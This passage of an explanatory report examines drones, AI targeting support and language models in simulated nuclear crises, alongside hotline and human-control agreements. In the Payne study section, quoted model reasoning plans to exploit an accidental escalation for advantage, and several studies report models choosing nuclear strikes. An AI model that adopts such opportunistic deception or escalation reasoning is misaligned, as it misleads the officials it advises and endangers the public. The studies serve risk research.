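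All three teams with crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would all be crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though seven games are too few to estimate how large the effect would be among other players.

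The players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Most of the discussion, however, was about preventing further attacks, not revenge. The drone teams wanted to deter Katunia too, through diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights. One threatened to strike if it lost another aircraft. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could weaken this restraint, especially in a country with few drones.

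He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot was rescued or captured, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

A Predator costs just over $4 million, and one player called it "mostly disposable". The drone that Iran shot down cost about thirty times as much, so its loss could have provoked more anger. Nobody played Katunia, so the games ended before it could respond. The players were American military planners, and a president may escalate more than planners advise, or less, as Kennedy did in 1962.

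### More flights and milder replies

According to Lin-Greenberg, leaders use drones more readily and respond more mildly when they lose them. At an event described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called the greater readiness a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they bear fewer of the consequences. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), similarly warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg also found in a separate wargame that rivals may be more willing to shoot at a drone if they expect little retaliation.

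The overall risk of escalation depends on the number of patrols, the chance that each is shot down, and the chance that a shootdown leads to wider fighting. Suppose a country flies 10 crewed patrols during a crisis, each with a 1% chance of being shot down, and each shootdown has a 50% chance of leading to wider fighting. The expected number of escalations is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05. Now suppose it flies 100 drone patrols instead, each with a 5% chance of being shot down, and each shootdown has only a 2% chance of leading to wider fighting. The expected number is 100 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.10, which is twice as high even though each loss is 25 times less likely to lead to wider fighting. The wargames measured only the response to a single loss, which is the third of these factors.

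### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. In the four days of fighting that followed, both countries used drones to damage each other for the first time, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary.

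The best-known figure, from an Indian military briefing published by the Embassy of India in Rabat (2025), is that Pakistan sent about 300 to 400 drones towards 36 locations on the night of 8–9 May. The Diplomat (2025) points out that India gave no concrete evidence for this. Clary found ample evidence of Indian air defences firing on the first two nights, but no images from those mornings of fallen Pakistani drones. Pakistan said that it had shot down 48 Indian drones between the evening of 8 May and midday on 9 May. Each count comes from the defending side, so the counts are better evidence that the attacks were large than of their exact size.

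Many of Pakistan's drones were reportedly cheap and basic, and may have been sent to clutter Indian radar screens and reveal the positions of air defences. India reportedly used the radar-hunting Harpy and its newer version, the Harop. A Harpy that searches for its own target is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Debris can identify the model, but it doesn't show how much autonomy India allowed it in use.

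Lin-Greenberg expected drones to calm crises partly because a government can quietly disown a drone it loses. In this case, denial made the exchange harder to interpret. Until the final night, Pakistan's military publicly denied sending drones. When India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars on the morning of 8 May, it described the attack as a reply of equal intensity, but Pakistanis who believed their government saw a new attack. Even those who didn't believe it might have seen escalation, because India had hit targets in Lahore and Karachi, the country's largest cities, while Pakistan's drones had gone to much smaller ones. If India intended an equal reply, this was a step towards inadvertent escalation.

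The attacks on Pakistan's radars also reduced the losses India could expect from later, heavier strikes, which in Ellsberg's terms lowered India's B. On the night of 9–10 May, India hit at least eleven sites, including airbases, with weapons including cruise missiles. An Indian air marshal said that India acted after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles the same night.

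Drones may still have delayed this. Manoj Joshi, an Indian defence analyst quoted in the Daily Sun, called them a "lower-level military option" than jets or heavy missiles, unless they were the prelude to a larger air campaign. Without drones, the two governments might have done less on 8 May or gone straight to missiles, and the sequence of events is consistent with either.

India also seems to have lost up to four crewed aircraft on 7 May, without losing a pilot. It neither confirmed nor denied the losses during the fighting. A government can therefore play down the loss of a crewed plane as well as that of a drone, at least when the crew survives.

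There was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. The clearest signal came on the morning of 10 May, when Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. American officials had been alarmed on 9 May by intelligence they did not make public. Clary suggests that the intelligence may have concerned Pakistan's nuclear readiness, but he can't confirm this. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says that the bases India struck probably included some with nuclear roles. There is almost no evidence for the rumour that India hit a nuclear storage site, and the Indian air force denied it.

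The fighting stopped that afternoon. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had pressed Pakistan's army chief to accept a ceasefire, and Pakistani officers repeatedly tried to speak to their Indian counterparts. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders responded to the Indian strikes and to American pressure, and may have believed they had made their point with their own missiles. They probably reached that view before they could know whether the missiles had hit anything. India apparently decided that further strikes weren't worth the danger. None of these reasons depends on the drones being uncrewed, although the low death toll, under 200 across both sides, may have made stopping easier. Gunfire and shelling in Kashmir caused much of that toll.

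### The attack on Russia's bombers

Three weeks later Ukraine used small explosive drones against aircraft in Russia's nuclear deterrent. It had planned the operation, called Spider's Web, for 18 months. It smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from trucks on 1 June. Ukrainian intelligence said that 117 drones had damaged or destroyed 41 planes, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

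The number of aircraft destroyed is much smaller. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* reports that Ukrainian government sources claimed "at least 13". Open-source analysts at Tochnyi used satellite images to confirm the loss of seven Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers, and said the drones might have damaged others. Janes (2025), a defence intelligence company, separately identified four destroyed Tu-95s and a transport plane at one of the bases from radar images. Eleven bombers is therefore a sound minimum. Ukraine's claim to have damaged or destroyed 34% of Russia's cruise-missile bombers includes planes that may fly again.

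Accounts conflict on how the drones found their targets. American University (2025) says that operators controlled them remotely from miles away. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* infers from the drones' short range and the likely absence of operators nearby that they followed pre-programmed routes or used onboard guidance. Xataka On's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* combines the two, with software completing a set route if the signal failed. Some such mixture is plausible. In every account, Ukrainian planners had already decided to attack bombers at particular bases, which is very different from sending a machine to look for something worth attacking.

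Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites if the attacks would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate. Russia's known response was conventional. The Soufan Center (2025) describes an assault with nearly 500 drones and missiles as a direct reply, though Russia had been bombarding Ukraine for more than three years and would probably have launched large attacks anyway. The conventional response doesn't show what Russian leaders considered or threatened in private.

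Their reasons for stopping there aren't publicly known, but deterrence theory suggests one. The raid did not hit Russia's missile submarines or land-based missiles, so its second-strike capability survived. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no Ukrainian nuclear strike to pre-empt. The same raid by the United States could have looked like the start of a disarming attack, and Russia's estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike (p) might have risen sharply. The restraint of June 2025 is therefore weak evidence about drone attacks between nuclear powers.

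Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers is much better evidence that drones make bold attacks more attractive, because it reached bases more than 1,000 miles from Ukrainian territory without risking any pilots. Lin-Greenberg's finding about restraint has little bearing here, since he studied a government that had lost a drone rather than one that had lost bombers in a drone attack, as Russia had.

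People piloted or programmed most of the drones in these confrontations, with the Harpy and Harop as possible exceptions. The cases therefore show how governments react to uncrewed weapons, but provide little evidence of how they would react to a weapon that chose its own target. A leader who treats the loss of a drone as minor might respond very differently to an attack that the other side blames on its own software.

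### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

AI's role in the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is better documented, but there it served as a decision-support system. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a successor to the 2017 drone-footage software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Anthropic's Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024. The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

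Officials have confirmed less than this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system. Scharre and Depp (2026) describe the AI as supporting intelligence analysis and planning, and say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

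The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Critics fear that nobody could properly check so many. The average rate doesn't prove this. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 57 hours of work a day, which seven or eight officers could manage. But some days may have been much busier than average, and the published figures don't include how long anyone spent on a target.

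On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps still didn't show the change. Klare writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but he also calls the role of AI unclear. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. More time for review would have helped only if the reviewer had checked a source other than the maps.

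## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The American officers who used Maven against Iran were choosing conventional targets. In a nuclear crisis, a leader's staff might also ask a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions, how to respond to the other side. Nobody outside government has seen what a model would advise in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have simulated crises and recorded what the models chose.

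### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one language model played all eight fictional countries, loosely modelled on real ones. The study tested five models in separate simulations, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Some simulations opened with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

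All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even from the peaceful start. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and hard to predict. The reasons the models generated before acting included deterrence and the advantages of striking first. The team warned that its wording of the prompts probably affected the results. It had no human players for comparison, but it cited Emery's earlier finding that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use than games between people.

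Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provided a human comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The game had no nuclear options. The teams first recommended when American forces should fire and how to use a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon, that it had misfired, and that there were Chinese casualties.

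GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model writing a whole team's discussion. The players could choose from 21 actions over the two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This count makes GPT-3.5 look better than it should, because it treats every action as equally important and GPT-3.5 was the model most likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets.

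The simulated discussions were a poor imitation of a real team's. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the simulated players, and it made no significant difference whether the prompt called them pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In October 1962, disagreement between Kennedy and his advisers, and by some accounts among the officers of B-59, helped to slow the crisis, but the simulations left out such disagreement.

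An instruction to avoid escalation also did not work as intended. The briefing listed the president's priorities as protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation, in that order. When the researchers included these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often than it did without them, and the two newer models held fire less often. The models may have followed the ranking and given more weight to the first two priorities.

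### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, designed a longer game in which both sides had nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played the leader of one of two fictional states. State Alpha had better technology and a larger nuclear arsenal, and State Beta had a larger army. The leaders closely resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev. Alpha's president was a young Harvard graduate with early failures abroad, and Beta's premier was a shrewd, theatrical party leader of humble origins.

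Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It declared what it intended to do (the signal), and then chose what it would actually do (the action).

The two sides chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first. They picked from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

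Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a side chose an option at the nuclear level, even just a signal, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three rungs higher. Only that side knew the change was an accident. If both sides act at this level for ten turns, at a 10% risk each time, the chance of at least one accident is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). In the actual games, 86% had at least one. That figure reflects Payne's settings and is not an estimate of how often real accidents happen.

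After an accident, the models could admit it in a public statement, much as Kennedy apologised after Maultsby's U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union. Several passages that Payne quotes contain plans to profit from the mistake. Gemini, for example, wrote that its accidental escalation had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this reputation to keep the territory it had gained.

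The table gives the highest level each model reached in its 14 appearances and its wins against the other two models. The appearances include both sides of each model's game against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
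| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 95% of the games and the level of threatening cities in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

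The 95% figure is a share of games, but AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which could be misread as a share of choices. The models made about 650 choices. Payne's appendix counts 28 choices at or above the level of a tactical strike that left the opponent another turn to respond. Even if both sides made a choice at that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. Some of these were threats, since two of the rungs above the first tactical strike are ultimatums. No people played the game, so it can't show whether they would have behaved differently, though AI Frontiers says a New York Post headline was accurate in calling the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war.

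Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to full surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option they chose was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent, but they never conceded anything. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. For tactical strikes and anything higher, the rate was 18% by Payne's main count and 14% by the count in the appendix.

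### What a deadline did

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its opponents took advantage of that. Under a deadline it was far more aggressive. In one such game against Gemini, it made a nuclear threat on turn 18 but took only conventional action. Gemini then predicted another conventional move. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

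The numbers are small, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2 was always going to win six of its 12 games, the chance that all four open-ended games would be among its losses is 1 in 33. Whether the deadlines caused the difference is less clear, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and one about the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

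A deadline can make a strike look better even to a player that is no more aggressive than before. The simple version of Ellsberg's critical risk set the value of no war at zero. Suppose that a side which holds back loses L even if nobody attacks, because time runs out while the other side is ahead. Striking then looks better when

p > (B − L)/(A − L).

When A is 100 and B is 95, the threshold is 0.95 if L is 0 and 0.5 if L is 90. If L is above 95, striking looks better even when the enemy is certain not to attack.

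GPT-5.2 reasoned this way on the last turn of another game. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical strike and won. The two sides were fighting over mining rights to rare minerals. The reasoning makes sense only if losing the game is the worst possible outcome, but it would be strange for a government to consider losing mining rights nearly as bad as a nuclear war, even if it valued them highly.

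### Did the rules reward escalation?

Under Payne's scoring, the side that took the more escalatory action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models didn't see the formula, but they could see the territory change after each turn.

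The rules also left out most of what made nuclear weapons revolutionary, because they did not guarantee retaliation. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. This makes the game a poor test of whether a model understands deterrence, which depends on the fear of retaliation.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the imminent-attack scenario, the models read that the side striking first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the alliance scenario, they read that backing down would drive allies away. But these instructions did not determine the result. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. In an imminent-attack game, Claude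 noted that its intelligence about the attack was only moderate-confidence and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

The settlement of October 1962 was a trade, which would have been hard to reach in this game because Payne's ladder had no option to exchange concessions. A leader could propose a ceasefire, but most of the other concessions were one-sided withdrawals. This probably partly explains why the models did not concede, although they also did not use the symbolic gestures, which would have given up almost nothing.

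Payne offers two possible explanations for the contrast between the models and human leaders. People may hold back from nuclear weapons partly out of horror, while a model reasons about nuclear war without feeling any. Or people may be less restrained than they seem, because no crisis between great powers has yet put them under enough pressure. Payne calls this survivorship bias, since we can only study crises that ended without nuclear use. As with the luck of 1962, the record is too short to decide between these explanations.

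### The same question, asked again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions instead of a long game. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

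Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap between 2% here and 95% in Payne's games arises because the 2% is measured per answer and the 95% per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rewards for escalation and from the two models escalating in response to each other, and a single question can't reproduce either effect.

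The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched in only 43% of escalation prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so they were measuring sensitivity to both option order and randomness. Someone using such a tool would also encounter both, and would probably see only one answer. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

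The country a model advised affected its choices more than the wording of the scenario did. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may come from bias, but they may also reflect real policy, such as North Korea's 2022 law on using nuclear weapons or Pakistan's threat to use them early in a war. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The effect was not significant for the other five models.

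A model that is cautious in a crisis may not favour arms control. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control agreements in about 70% of answers, though only GLM was among the most forceful in escalation. The models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The original options had hidden this willingness to bargain, as the list of options also did in Payne's games.

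### Asking in Japanese

The language of the question can also change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional state called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its rival could not retaliate. The prompt stressed that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Launching guaranteed victory in all three versions, but it was the only way to win when Alpha was far behind and unnecessary when Alpha was far ahead. Each model answered every version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

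The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and then in Japanese.

| | Alpha far behind | Level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. Where Japanese made a difference, it made the models more restrained. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons describes the victims' suffering more, and that this influences models reasoning in Japanese. The models did use moral language more often in Japanese. But the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 written explanations, and other languages also had large effects. When Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet never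 launched in French either, and Gemini Pro launched every time in French, compared with 53% in English. A version of Claude also translated the prompts, so the translations may have differed in more than language.

Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With the prompt in English and Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. This supports the idea that the language of the reasoning matters. But the rate had been 40% without the instruction, so adding one sentence telling Sonnet to reason in English raised it by 53 percentage points, a larger effect than the move from English to Japanese had in the original test.

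The test provides little evidence about a crisis between two nuclear powers, because the rival was defenceless and the model faced no threat of retaliation. It isolates moral restraint, but only within a board game. Touchent chose that setting because several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. The experiment could not count such refusals, although they are also a kind of restraint.

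GPT-5.2 appears in all three of the 2026 studies. It lost Payne's open-ended games by being too restrained, rarely chose nuclear use in the benchmark, and launched against a defenceless country at least 93% of the time in Touchent's game. The first two results gave no reason to expect the third. Finding out how a model would advise a government therefore requires testing it on something close to the actual task.

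### From simulation to advice

AI Frontiers objects that these experiments test the wrong thing. No government has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would not follow a model's advice against their own judgement. It adds that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

The objection is strong against the idea of a model starting a war by itself but weaker against concerns about advice, which can affect a decision even if nobody defers to it. A leader usually chooses among options that a staff has prepared, and an officer who used a model to draft them might not mention it. Rivera and colleagues worried that people facing too much information would carry out a model's suggestions with little thought. They didn't measure this, but the worry seems reasonable given the automation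 bias experiments on people monitoring a system.

AI Frontiers says that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American options of October 1962 came up in the first days and were later dropped. It also expects manoeuvring hypersonic missiles to cut the time for a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. Kennedy had six days, which gave him time to reject the air strike. A language model can write a list of options in seconds, but if the list includes a nuclear threat, a president with six minutes to decide may have only that list to consider.

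Advisers can also exploit a model's inconsistent answers to support an option they already favour. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 10% of runs on a particular question, an adviser who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.9^10), and can then present it as the model's answer.

The models in these studies worked only from text that researchers had written. A military system would have its own instructions, intelligence reports and tools, and Jensen and colleagues point out that it might behave differently from the basic model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may be more or less cautious. In all five experiments, the models either decided alone or answered a question that nobody acted on. None compared the decisions of people who had a model's advice with those of people who didn't. Jensen and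 colleagues list work of this kind as a next step, along with giving their own scenarios to human experts.

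## Hotlines and promises of human control

A leader who doubts what the software reports about an enemy can try asking the enemy directly. This was slow during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his coded cables to a telegraph messenger on a bicycle.

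### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and opened the line that August. Teleprinters exchanged encrypted text by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language. Text was less likely than a phone call to be mistranslated or prompt a hasty reply.

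The two governments first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. The hotline helps when a leader knows what his forces are doing and wants to explain it. It would not have helped Kennedy with B-59, since he didn't know what was happening on board.

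In a 1971 agreement, each side also promised to tell the other about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, about unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and about planned missile launches in the other's direction.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for American and Soviet captains and pilots. During the 1960s, crews from the two navies had cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required ships shadowing another ship to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and pilots could not drop objects near ships in a hazardous way. Each navy gave three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. After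 an incident, the two navies exchanged information through their attachés, and their delegations met every year to review complaints.

Officers on both sides credited the agreement with making encounters safer, though it did not limit the number of ships or weapons or set a minimum distance between ships. It could not settle disputes about who was allowed where, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea over such a dispute. But its rules would probably have forbidden the cannon fire and searchlights that blinded Savitsky on the tower of B-59.

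### A version for autonomous weapons

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for CNAS. States would tell each other about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Their officers would consult when questions came up, possibly over a hotline during an incident. The agreement could also include rules of the road for uncrewed ships and aircraft.

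A navy might announce, for example, that its uncrewed boats will treat anything within 500 metres as a threat. That would make inadvertent escalation less likely, because a rival captain would know what distance to keep. But the captain would also know that it is safe to come as close as 501 metres, and anyone who wanted to provoke a shot would know how. Governments would therefore probably disclose only the limits they want others to respect.

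The naval precedent applies less well to autonomous weapons, for two reasons. A Soviet captain could answer a signal, and his superiors could discipline him if he broke the rules. If an uncrewed boat breaks them, the other side can't easily tell whether it was following orders or malfunctioning, and its owner may not want to admit that the software is unreliable. The agreement would also be little help during a fight between swarms, which Altmann and Sauer think could escalate in under a minute. It would mostly help before an encounter, when each side learns what to expect, and afterwards, when someone has to explain what happened.

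An incidents agreement is a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed arms cuts. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recommend such measures in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, partly because it may be too early for arms control while states are still working out what they want from military AI.

The main existing measure is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding statement that the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states say they will test military AI rigorously, train its users to recognise automation bias, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first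 version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that sentence from the final text in November 2023.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

A year later, Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to similar wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that before that, when American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway systems as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

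When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so software could still read the warning data, choose the targets and write the president's list of options. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement much more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The American pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further than the statement because it also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, and decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

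"Human control" is also vague about which human, what that person must know, and how much time they must have. Perimeter, with its official in the bunker, would arguably comply, and so would Lin's fully automated chain from the sensors to a leader's desk. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the principle is necessary but has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, he quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, a role that the 2024 statement does not forbid.

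The statement is not a treaty, and neither side can check that the other is keeping to it. But it gives officials in both countries something to cite when a colleague proposes automating a launch, and Sullivan thought it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

Russia did not take part. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022, and India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia has made no comparable joint pledge. This isn't evidence that it means to automate a launch, but the omission is more worrying than it would be from a country without a system like Perimeter.

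Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Xi also proposed a mechanism for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

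### The US–China channel of 2026

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks. Sullivan says this changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used nearly the same words but called the technology AI.

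The announcements did not define "incident". In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that the two governments also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He described the channel as one the two countries were still setting up, and it is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

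The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents should trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

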